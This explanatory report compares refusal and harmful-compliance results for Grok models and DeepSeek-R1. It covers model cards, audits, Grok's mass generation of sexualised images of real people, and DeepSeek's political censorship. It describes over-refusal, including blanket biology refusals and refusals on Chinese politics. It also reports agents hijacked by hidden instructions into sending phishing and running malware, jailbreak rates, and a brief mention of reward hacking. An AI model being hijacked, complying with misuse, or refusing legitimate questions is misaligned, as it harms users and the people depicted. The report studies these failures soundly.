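xAI reported separately on a new input filter for restricted biology and chemistry. The filter missed 3% of direct requests about biology and none about chemistry. When the requests included a prompt injection, text designed to override a system's instructions, the misses rose to 20% and 12%. xAI didn't report how many harmless science questions the filter blocked.

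### Grok 4.20: training the model to reason about the policy

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, repeats the aim of refusing clear intent to break the law without over-refusing, but describes a more elaborate training method. xAI first used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The examples included reasoning about the refusal policy, so the model practised working out how the policy applied to a request as well as what to answer.

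xAI compares this step to deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI. In OpenAI's version, researchers show a model a written policy and collect responses whose reasoning applies it correctly. They then remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on what is left. The model learns to recall the policy when it needs it, so the safeguard no longer depends on the policy's text being in the system prompt.

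The next step was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own responses and training makes the ones that score well more likely. xAI used both harmless and harmful queries to improve the boundary between what Grok refuses and what it answers. In principle, if the scoring penalises both refusing harmless prompts and helping with harmful ones, the model can improve its score only by getting better at telling them apart, not just by refusing more or less often.

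For certain domains, xAI also used techniques similar to safe completion, another OpenAI method, which rewards a model for giving as much help as it safely can instead of making it choose between a full answer and a refusal. For example, the model might answer a question about a dangerous chemical with safety advice but no recipe.

The table compares the results in the three cards. Ranges cover different configurations of a model, such as Grok 4.20's single-agent and multi-agent modes. AgentHarm and AgentDojo are published tests of models that use tools to carry out tasks.

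| Share of attempts in which the model complied or the attack succeeded | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 0.00 (English only) | 0.05–0.07 | 0.00 |
| Jailbreak in the user's message | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Jailbreak in the system prompt | 0.01 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00 |
| AgentHarm, no jailbreak | 0.14 | 0.04–0.14 | 0.30 |
| AgentDojo | 0.02 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.33 |

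Grok 4.20's rate of 0.00 on direct requests is more impressive than Grok 4's because xAI describes the test set as covering all six languages. It suggests the new training worked on the kind of request the test contains. But none of the three cards gives a false refusal rate, so readers can't tell whether Grok 4.20 became better at recognising harmful requests or just refused more often. They also can't check the promise not to over-refuse.

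### Worse results on longer tasks

The AgentHarm benchmark tests whether a model will carry out explicitly malicious tasks such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Grok 4.20 refused practically every harmful question in a chat, but it complied with 30% of the AgentHarm tasks without any jailbreak, about twice the rate of Grok 4. xAI wrote that Grok 4.20 refused most of the requests and that the company would explore further protections, such as real-time monitoring.

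One possible explanation is that training on single messages, like those in xAI's refusal test, doesn't carry over to tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps. The change was even larger on AgentDojo, a test that hides hostile instructions in the material a model reads while working. These attacks succeeded against Grok 4.20 in 33% of cases, compared with 2% for Grok 4. AgentDojo tests whose instructions a model follows and doesn't directly measure refusals, but a hijacked model can do harm that its user never asked for.

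xAI also ran an automated audit, using an internal tool based on Petri 2.0, an auditing program from Anthropic. Starting from scenarios written by people, the tool builds detailed situations that press the model to misbehave. The table shows how often each model cooperated with misuse.

| Audit setting | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Agentic tasks | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
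| With a system prompt that encourages misuse | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 14% of the audit's chat scenarios, although its harmful compliance rate on xAI's standard refusal test was 0.00. The audit applies more pressure than that test and uses scenarios designed to find failures, so the 14% doesn't estimate how often Grok cooperates with misuse in ordinary use. The difference between the two results shows how much a harmful compliance rate depends on how the tester asks.

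The last row matters most for businesses that build products on Grok, because they write their own system prompts. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of the scenarios where the system prompt encouraged misuse, while such a prompt did not have this effect on the earlier models. xAI called this a side effect of training the model to follow system prompts more closely. A malicious deployer could still weaken the refusal policy with a few sentences, even though moving it into the model's training should have made it harder to remove.

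### Grok 4.5 and 4.6: the first false refusal figures

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) came out six days after the model's launch in July, a much shorter delay than for Grok 4. It describes layers of protection: safety training, system prompts meant to discourage needless refusals of harmless or hypothetical discussions, and filters that some services add. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) followed in August and compares that model with Grok 4.5.

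| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests answered | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Standard jailbreaks that succeeded | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT requests answered | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Non-malicious but high-risk biology requests refused | 83.3% | 90.7% |

The general test is harder than the one for Grok 4 in one respect, because SpaceXAI included requests whose intent ranged from overt to well hidden. Grok 4.6 answered fewer than 1% of them. It did worse than its predecessor on StrongREJECT, a published set of forbidden requests used to test resistance to jailbreaks, though its rate of 3.9% was still low. The company's own collection of jailbreaks, by contrast, had become almost useless against Grok 4.6, so the safeguards may have adapted to the attacks SpaceXAI used most.

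The biology row instead measures refusals of prompts that SpaceXAI describes as non-malicious but potentially helpful to someone trying to cause harm, and it reports only the most severe group. Grok 4.6 refused nine in ten of them. A policy of refusing only clear intent would have required it to answer, so SpaceXAI had adopted a much stricter rule for this material. The refusals may be justified, because a single mistake could contribute to a pandemic, but they also deny answers to people who had shown no bad intent. SpaceXAI presents the increase in refusals as part of its safety results.

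Both cards include a false refusal rate, but only for cybersecurity. It comes from HackerBench, an internal test that mixes harmless security tasks with harmful, borderline and dual-use requests that SpaceXAI thinks a model should refuse. Dual-use requests could help either an attacker or a defender. SpaceXAI ran all the models with their developers' standard safeguards.

| Model | Harmful or dual-use requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
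|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.7% | 0.0% |

Grok 4.6 outperformed every other model on this test, contrary to Grok's reputation. It refused more of the risky requests than Claude did and made no false refusals. Taken at face value, this would mean that Grok faces no trade-off between false refusals and harmful answers in cybersecurity.

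This comparison is open to doubt, though, because SpaceXAI wrote the test and decided which requests models should refuse. Security professionals routinely make dual-use requests, and another company may want its model to answer them, so part of the gap may come from different refusal policies. SpaceXAI labelled the column "Harmful Compliance" in the first version of the Grok 4.5 card, then changed the label to harmful and dual-use compliance six days later without changing the numbers.

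The harmless tasks also seem to have been easy. Four of the five models refused none of them, so the test could hardly show differences in false refusals. XSTest and OR-Bench avoid this by using harmless prompts that look harmful. For general conversation, the SpaceXAI card on Grok 4.5 mentions paired harmless prompts that guard against over-refusal, but it doesn't report how many the model refused.

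### A harder test in biology

LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested for both kinds of error with harder material. Its benchmark combines routine tasks adapted from published research with 46 tasks that look like ordinary research but hide a hazard, for instance in attached data or a mislabelled file. A model that reacts only to words such as "pathogen" will refuse routine tasks and miss the hidden hazards.

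Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, according to SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026). It was the only model LatchBio tested that scored above 50% on both measures. If Grok refused all the routine tasks it didn't complete, its false refusal rate was about 35% and its Youden's J was 0.24. That is the best balance in the test, but far from the near-perfect scores on HackerBench. Users didn't state their intentions in the hazardous tasks, and Grok failed to refuse about four in ten of them.

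SpaceXAI wrote in the same article that it considers the risk from over-refusal as serious as the risk of aiding malicious use. It argued that refusing routine work can slow researchers and public health programmes trying to detect outbreaks. Röttger and colleagues don't consider the two problems equivalent. SpaceXAI's position is reasonable for a laboratory that depends on a model to monitor disease, but most false refusals only delay a researcher, while help with a biological weapon could kill many people. The company's own model seems to reflect this difference, since it refuses most of the riskiest biology requests even when they aren't malicious.

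SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 in September 2026 with what it called an entirely new set of safeguards. Its *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that the model let through 3.3% of risky dual-use prompts on a newer version of HackerBench "while rarely blocking legitimate security work", but gives no rate for how often it blocked such work. Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026) relayed the company's claim of record results on HackerBench and the LatchBio test. However, Grok 4.7 scored 62.4% on LatchBio's test, and Grok 4.6 had already averaged 62.1% on a score that combines refusals of hazardous tasks with completion of routine ones. If the two figures are comparable, the new safeguards made almost no difference on that test.

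The announcement doesn't link to a model card for Grok 4.7, although xAI promises on its *Trust & Safety* page to publish a detailed card for each frontier model. Without one, outsiders can't compare Grok 4.7 with earlier versions on general refusals or StrongREJECT.

### The Anti-Defamation League's index

The Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* in January 2026. The report covers more than 25,000 chats across 37 sub-categories of bias against Jews, bias against Zionists and Zionism, and extremism. Both people and AI systems evaluated the chats.

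Grok came last with 21 points out of 100, and Anthropic's Claude came first with 80, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots*. ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek scored in between. Grok was particularly weak at keeping track of context over several turns and at analysing images and documents with harmful content.

JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem* reported that the League held the chats between August and October 2025. That was after the MechaHitler incident and before Grok 4.1, so the result doesn't cover the models that xAI trained on its refusal policy. But it suggests that the safeguards xAI had added by then did little to prevent this kind of material. Grok 4's policy covered crimes and threats of serious harm, and a user can ask for an antisemitic argument without planning either.

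The League wanted models to recognise hateful claims and argue against them, so a model could lose points on the index by responding without challenging the claim. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of harmful compliance. The score also depends partly on which criticism of Zionism the League counts as bias, which is disputed. Neither point fully explains the 59-point gap between Grok and Claude, but the index is weak evidence of how often Grok would refuse a dangerous request.

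### Microsoft's assessment

In its catalogue entry for Grok 4.20 (listed as *grok-4-20-reasoning*), Microsoft reports that it found the model less safe than the others it had evaluated and offered through the same sales channel. Grok was more likely to produce hateful, sexual or violent content, or content that glorified self-harm. Microsoft also describes the rate of successful jailbreaks as significantly higher than for other models.

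The finding applied to several versions of Grok. Microsoft calls Grok 4 less aligned than the alternatives in its *grok-4* entry, and it judged Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4.3 less safe in *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning* and *grok-4.3*. Microsoft earns money when customers choose Grok, so it has little reason to exaggerate the model's faults. But it compared Grok only with models in its own catalogue, and the entries don't discuss false refusals, so Grok could also be more willing to answer harmless questions.

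Microsoft and xAI tested Grok differently, which may explain why Microsoft's conclusion appears to contradict the jailbreak rates of 0.01 to 0.02 that xAI reported for Grok 4.20. xAI used jailbreak templates that fit in a single message and requests that violated its own policy, which centres on breaking the law. Microsoft also counted hateful and sexual content, much of which is legal and which xAI may never have intended Grok to refuse. Microsoft hosts Grok on its own servers, so its tests may not have included xAI's input filters. It's unclear from the catalogue descriptions how much each difference matters. Other researchers have measured harmful compliance more directly by running Grok 4 on HarmBench and Grok 4.20 on biology prompts.

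Microsoft responded by adding safeguards. Its version of Grok 4.1 includes a safety prompt that, according to Microsoft, customers can't disable, whereas Mistral left its safety prompt for deployers to switch on. Customers who use Grok 4.20 must add safety messages to the system prompt and run Microsoft's content filter. Microsoft warns that the two measures together probably won't remove all the risks, and tells customers to test the model themselves before putting it into a product.

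## Grok's image generator and sexualised pictures of real people

xAI's model cards mostly report how Grok responds in writing. Grok can also generate images and edit photographs, and in the winter of 2025–26 people used it to make sexualised pictures of real women, men and children. Most evidence about low-refusal models comes from prompts that testers wrote. In this case researchers could count what a product sold as permissive had produced for the public.

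xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" in August 2025, which let users of Grok's website generate adult content, including full nudity, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by a European non-profit. The surge itself took place on X, the social network that belongs to the same company. Grok has an account there. Anyone could mention it underneath a stranger's photograph and ask for an altered version, which the account then posted in public.

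Some users were making sexualised pictures of real people with Grok by the summer of 2025, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). X began offering a feature for altering photographs on December 29, The Independent reported, and two days later Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

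Grok typically refused to produce nudity but agreed to put people from photographs in revealing clothes, according to a Washington Post report cited in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. AI Forensics found that plain requests worked without a jailbreak. Grok's refusals therefore depended on how much the picture showed, not whether the person in it had consented.

A model can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it consents to an edit, but X could check whether the request came from the person who posted it, which is a good clue. For *Grok Unleashed*, AI Forensics' first report on the incident, Bouchaud (2026) analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. Of the mentions made in replies, 97.5% came from someone other than the original post's author. In several cases, a teenager posted a picture with an innocent request, and other users replied with sexual requests that Grok carried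 out.

### How many images Grok made

Three groups used large samples to estimate the share of images that were sexualised. Bouchaud had a Google model label 20,000 images. Conger and colleagues used one model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation, drew a random sample and labelled it with the help of AI.

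| Estimate | Period | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 – January 1 | 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 – January 8 | 525,000 images from January 1–7 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 – January 8 | 20,000 of 4.6 million images | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million, including about 23,000 of children |

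Sampling error has little effect on the center's main figure. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the raw count as 12,995 of the 20,000 images, which implies a 95% margin of about 0.7 percentage points, or some 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is much less precise because it is based on 101 images. Sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

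Labelling errors and definitions add more uncertainty. Bouchaud checked the automatic labels by hand on only 100 images, which leaves a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The center counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, while Conger and colleagues counted only women and described their estimate as conservative. As SpaceDaily noted, the center didn't say how many people had not consented to their pictures. Its three million images may therefore include some that adults requested of themselves.

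Estimates of the rate vary even more. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the AI detection company Copyleaks found about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on December 31 in the stream it was watching. An analysis reported by Bloomberg found up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour over 24 hours, or about 112 a minute. The center's total works out at 190 a minute. Even the lower of the two large totals, 1.8 million in nine days, far exceeds what specialised sites had collected. Conger and colleagues compared it with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

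### What a count can and can't show

A benchmark percentage measures how often a model complies with the prompts a tester chose, but not how many people will make such requests, how easily they can make them or how many others will see the results. These factors matter because a low rate can still produce a lot of harm. xAI's first model card would have rounded a harmful compliance rate of 0.4% to 0.00, but if users sent ten million harmful requests to a model with that rate, it would comply with 40,000 of them.

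A count of harmful images doesn't give a harmful compliance rate. Grok could have produced three million sexualised images by granting all of three million requests or a tenth of 30 million. A larger sample of images wouldn't settle this, because refused requests produce no images. Bouchaud's 53% is a share of Grok's output, so it can't be compared with the percentages from XSTest or HarmBench.

Researchers have only partial data on how many requests Grok received. Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of the 50,000 mentions asked for an image, but didn't match those requests to Grok's replies. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues sampled three months of activity on X and found that Grok responded to 62% of requests of all kinds, but a missing response isn't necessarily a refusal.

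*Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), collected requests instead of images. It found more than 1,600 in one hour on January 7. About 72% concerned women, and 98% of those were sexual. CIR searched by keyword, so these percentages don't describe image requests in general. It didn't report how many requests Grok fulfilled. Only xAI's logs could supply the full number for Grok's own app and website, where people make requests in private.

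### The restrictions and what still got through

Musk first put the responsibility on users, writing on January 3 that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X then limited image generation to paying subscribers, on January 8 according to Conger and colleagues and on January 9 according to AI Forensics. This reduced the number of images, but subscribers could still make the same kind of pictures. CIR saw one advantage in the paywall, since billing details make abusers easier to trace.

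On January 14 and 15, X blocked the Grok account worldwide from altering photographs to show real people in revealing clothing. For images that Grok generated from scratch, the block applied only in places where such pictures were illegal.

AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to below 10% on January 13–14. Most of that drop came before X announced the second restriction, so it could reflect the paywall, safeguards X had already quietly introduced, or users losing interest. Conger and colleagues observed afterwards that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

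The restrictions left a larger gap because they didn't cover the app and website. AI Forensics could still obtain sexualised images of individuals on January 20. It also examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity, and reported suspected images of minors to the French authorities. The Internet Watch Foundation, a UK charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material, had found that people used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator.

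Common Sense Media, a US organisation that rates media and technology for families, tested Grok from November 2025 to January 22, 2026, using accounts for teenagers on the app, the website and X. It rated the risk "unacceptable". The website didn't check ages, and harmful content appeared even in the mode for children. After the January restrictions, testers still found it relatively easy to obtain revealing pictures of real people with a free account and without sophisticated jailbreaks. The organisation didn't publish a success rate.

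Existing images also remained online. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the center's sample were still accessible on X on January 15. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit material that remained on Grok's platform. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that a Reuters test had found Grok still made sexualised images even when the user stated that the subject had not consented. The article did not say when Reuters ran the test. This is a worse failure than misjudging an ambiguous request, because the user had stated the lack of consent, which the model could not otherwise have determined.

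None of these groups measured whether the restrictions also blocked legitimate images, so the false refusal rate of Grok's image tool is unknown. If Grok applies X's rule as written, it must produce some false refusals, because the rule covers real people in revealing clothing whether or not they consent. Grok would have to refuse an adult editing a beach photograph of herself, or a shop changing the colour of a swimsuit on a model it had hired.

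The paywall was even less selective. Verified users had made only 22% of the images in AI Forensics' data before the paywall, so it cut off the accounts behind most of Grok's output, whatever their users requested. Around half of the images did not show anyone in minimal attire. Some of those were still harmful, including Nazi and Islamic State propaganda that Bouchaud found, but many users with harmless requests presumably lost access too.

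CIR argued that X could have blocked most of the abuse without refusing many ordinary requests. More than half of the requests it collected contained similar or repeated wording whose only purpose was to undress or degrade someone. A filter for such phrases should rarely affect an ordinary request, though CIR didn't test one, and users would soon find other words. On January 9, its analysts identified two workarounds in 15 minutes that people were already using to make abusive images of children.

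### Other companies' image tools

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from several companies, including Grok 4.1 Fast, but tested Grok only on written prompts and questions about images. Its image generation tests covered only Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5.

| Share of results judged safe | Nano Banana Pro | Seedream 4.5 |
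|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful prompts | 60% | 48% |
| Adversarial prompts | 54% | 20% |

Neither Nano Banana Pro nor Seedream came close to refusing everything it should have. Ma and colleagues report that Nano Banana Pro tended to turn an unsafe prompt into a safer picture, while Seedream either refused outright or let the harmful request through. The prompts asked for new images across many kinds of harm, so the results give little evidence of how either tool would handle a stranger's photograph.

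CIR's comparison is closer to the incident but isn't a controlled test. CIR notes that people had abused ChatGPT and Nano Banana far less visibly, and credits basic safeguards such as ChatGPT's filter on unsafe prompts and Google's ban on sexually explicit content. The safeguards probably helped, but those tools also don't reply in public beneath other people's photographs, so abuse of them would be harder to see and would spread less. Without a test that sends the same photographs and requests to every tool, the size of the difference in harmful compliance is unknown.

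### Investigations and the EU ban

French authorities opened an investigation on January 2, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok ten days later. California's attorney general began an inquiry on January 14. In India, X blocked about 3,500 posts and removed more than 600 accounts after the government intervened, according to BABL AI's *Ofcom Opens Probe into X as Global Regulators Move Against Grok*.

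The UK regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on January 12. When X announced its new safeguards three days later, Ofcom (2026) welcomed them but kept the case open. The maximum penalty is £18 million or 10% of X's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

In October Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law. It narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints after X changed its systems to keep pornography from children and unverified users. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still lists the case as open. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs that the regulator hadn't known what Grok had done until it investigated, according to the transcript in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026).

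In July, the MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). The case will test whether an AI company is liable for what its model produces.

The European Commission ordered X on January 8 to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The investigation had no outcome by December 3, when Vergnolle (2026) pointed out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One of the reports had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

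The Digital Services Act covers Grok on X but not Grok's own app and website, according to AI Forensics, so X could comply while the same capability remained available there. A newer EU ban on AI "nudification" apps, which make people in photographs appear undressed, may close that gap. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, as part of the AI Act, which regulates AI systems as well as the companies that deploy them. The National Law Review reported in July that the ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

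Vergnolle doubts that more legislation is the best remedy when regulators have yet to enforce the rules they have. The Grok case supports her view with respect to X, because the Commission already had powers over the platform in January. The new ban gives regulators a more direct way to act on Grok's own app and website, but they will have to decide whether it covers a general-purpose tool that can undress people in pictures or only apps built solely to do so.

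## DeepSeek: few refusals of harmful requests, many of political ones

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled leading US models in mathematics and programming, and published its weights under the permissive MIT License. Without DeepSeek's own filter, R1 gave unsafe answers more often than its main rivals and refused few risky questions. It was far less willing to discuss Chinese politics, so its reputation for rarely refusing holds only for some subjects.

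### Safety training near the end

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the company trained the model. They began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned to predict text from web pages and e-books. From it they first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program scored them for correctness and format. Training then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

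Advantage of an answer = (its score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The scores did not measure harm, so this method did not train R1-Zero to refuse dangerous requests.

R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it in four stages:

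1. The model imitated thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning improved its reasoning and rewarded it for keeping to one language.
3. It imitated a broader set of examples that included writing and other general tasks, some of them reused from the training of DeepSeek's V3 chatbot.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning covered general requests as well as reasoning problems.

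DeepSeek rewarded R1 for safety only in the fourth stage of training. One model scored responses for safety and another scored them for helpfulness. DeepSeek had trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It used the two scores only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. Longer training with them could have led to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of giving better answers. R1 may already have learned to refuse some requests when it was trained on the examples reused from V3.

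Each general prompt belonged to either a safety set or a helpfulness set, and R1 received only the matching score. The safety score did not penalize needless refusals, because they are safe, so any pressure against them had to come from the helpfulness prompts.

### DeepSeek's own safety tests

DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions, half in Chinese and half in English, about discrimination, crime, harm to people and ethics. GPT-4o labelled each response as unsafe, safe or a refusal. DeepSeek tested its own models with and without the filter it runs on its service. The results for other companies' models include any filters those companies use. In the table, the share of safe answers is 100% minus the shares of unsafe answers and refusals.

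| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 85.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 17.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6% | 8.1% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |

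Without the filter, R1 gave the largest share of unsafe answers. Claude refused even less often but gave fewer than half as many unsafe answers, so R1's low refusal rate doesn't explain its result. Claude usually responded with something safe, such as an answer that pointed out the risks. Qwen refused about as often as R1 and gave about half as many unsafe answers. The questions were about risky subjects, so these rates don't measure false refusals.

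Without the filter, 28.9% of R1's answers on illegal and criminal behaviour were unsafe, the highest rate of any model in the test, compared with 14.1% for Claude and 22.5% for GPT-4o. The filter reduced R1's rate to 6.6%. Guo and colleagues write that R1 performs exceptionally well in this category, which is true only with the filter.

DeepSeek also reported results on six published benchmarks. It took four from Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard, where R1 scored close to its rivals, and ran the other two itself. On one of those two, HarmBench, unfiltered R1 responded safely to 35% of prompts, compared with 67% for V3, 72.7% for GPT-4o, 83.3% for Claude and 84% for o1. R1's score rose to 58% when DeepSeek judged only the final answer, so some of the harmful material appeared only in the reasoning. With the filter, R1 scored 89.3%, or 96.3% on the final answer alone.

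DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench result to copyright prompts, such as requests for song lyrics, which R1 agreed to write out. This can't be the whole explanation if DeepSeek used HarmBench's usual mix of prompts, because copyright accounts for only a quarter of the benchmark's text behaviours and R1 failed on 65% of prompts.

For a third test, DeepSeek translated its own questions into 50 languages. R1 scored 74.2% without its filter, about the same as GPT-4o, and 85.9% with it, close to Claude's 88.3%. A safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none, so a model that refused every question would have scored 80%, more than R1 without its filter.

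### A filter that stays on DeepSeek's servers

DeepSeek calls its filter a risk control system. After each exchange, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3 with eleven written safety standards, and V3 checks whether R1's response breaks any of them. The service can then retract the exchange. The filter does not review harmful requests that contain none of the keywords.

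The filter reduced R1's unsafe answers by 16.7 percentage points and raised its refusals by 21.7 points. If it only replaced answers with refusals, it must also have removed safe answers to at least 5% of the questions.

The keyword list and the V3 reviewer are separate software on DeepSeek's servers, so they don't affect conversations with a downloaded copy of R1. The unfiltered results in the table therefore apply to people who run R1 themselves.

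Guo and colleagues recommend that developers building services on R1 add a similar system, and they published the instructions they give V3 for the review. As with Mistral's optional safety prompt, deployers can choose whether to add it, but this system takes more work because they need to run a second model to review flagged conversations.

### The US government's evaluation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. In September 2025, NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Most of the 19 benchmarks measured ability rather than safety.

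In CAISI's tests, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. When CAISI ran the models as agents, R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from the user's task. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

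The jailbreak result doesn't show how often DeepSeek's models answer the same requests without a jailbreak, and NIST reported no false refusal rate in its summary.

*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's service. The tests therefore excluded DeepSeek's filter, which makes the comparison with closed models less fair to the service, but not to the model that people download. One of the US models, gpt-oss, also has open weights, so if it contributed to the 8%, provider-side filters probably don't explain the whole gap.

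The US government also had an interest in the outcome. The evaluation followed from President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as evidence that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. His conclusions go beyond what the safety tests measured. The jailbreak result is still credible, because DeepSeek's own tests found the same weakness in unfiltered R1.

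CAISI also asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics and got similar results in English and Chinese, according to iHLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. This counts what the models asserted, so it doesn't show how often they refused.

### Refusals on Chinese politics

Chinese rules issued in 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies must complete a security assessment before they offer many such services to the public. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) tested whether models from China refuse more political questions than models from elsewhere. They wrote 145 questions based on Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia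 pages and events that censors had removed from social media. They asked most of the nine models each question 100 times, in separate conversations.

DeepSeek refused about 36% of the questions when they were asked in Chinese. GPT-4o refused none, and the highest rate among the non-Chinese models was 2.8%. Another Chinese model, from BaiChuan, refused more often than DeepSeek, at 60%. DeepSeek had the highest share of completely inaccurate answers, about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models that Pan and Xu checked for accuracy.

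Thirty of the questions were about less sensitive topics, and the gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on these. A general tendency to refuse, or weaker technology, would have affected these questions too. The Chinese models also refused these questions less often than the whole set, so DeepSeek's refusal rate on the other 115 must have been higher than its overall 36%.

The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, so their training data may play a part. But this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and non-Chinese models. Pan and Xu suspect that companies restrict their models to comply with the law, though they note their study can't prove it.

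R1 without its filter refused only 5.6% of DeepSeek's 1,120 risky questions. The model usually responds to questions about crime but seems to avoid a large share of questions about dissidents and protests. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, and Pan and Xu used DeepSeek through its programming interface. Asking who a dissident is does no harm, so refusing to answer is a false refusal even if Chinese law requires it. Some refusals have no clear political purpose. For example, DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

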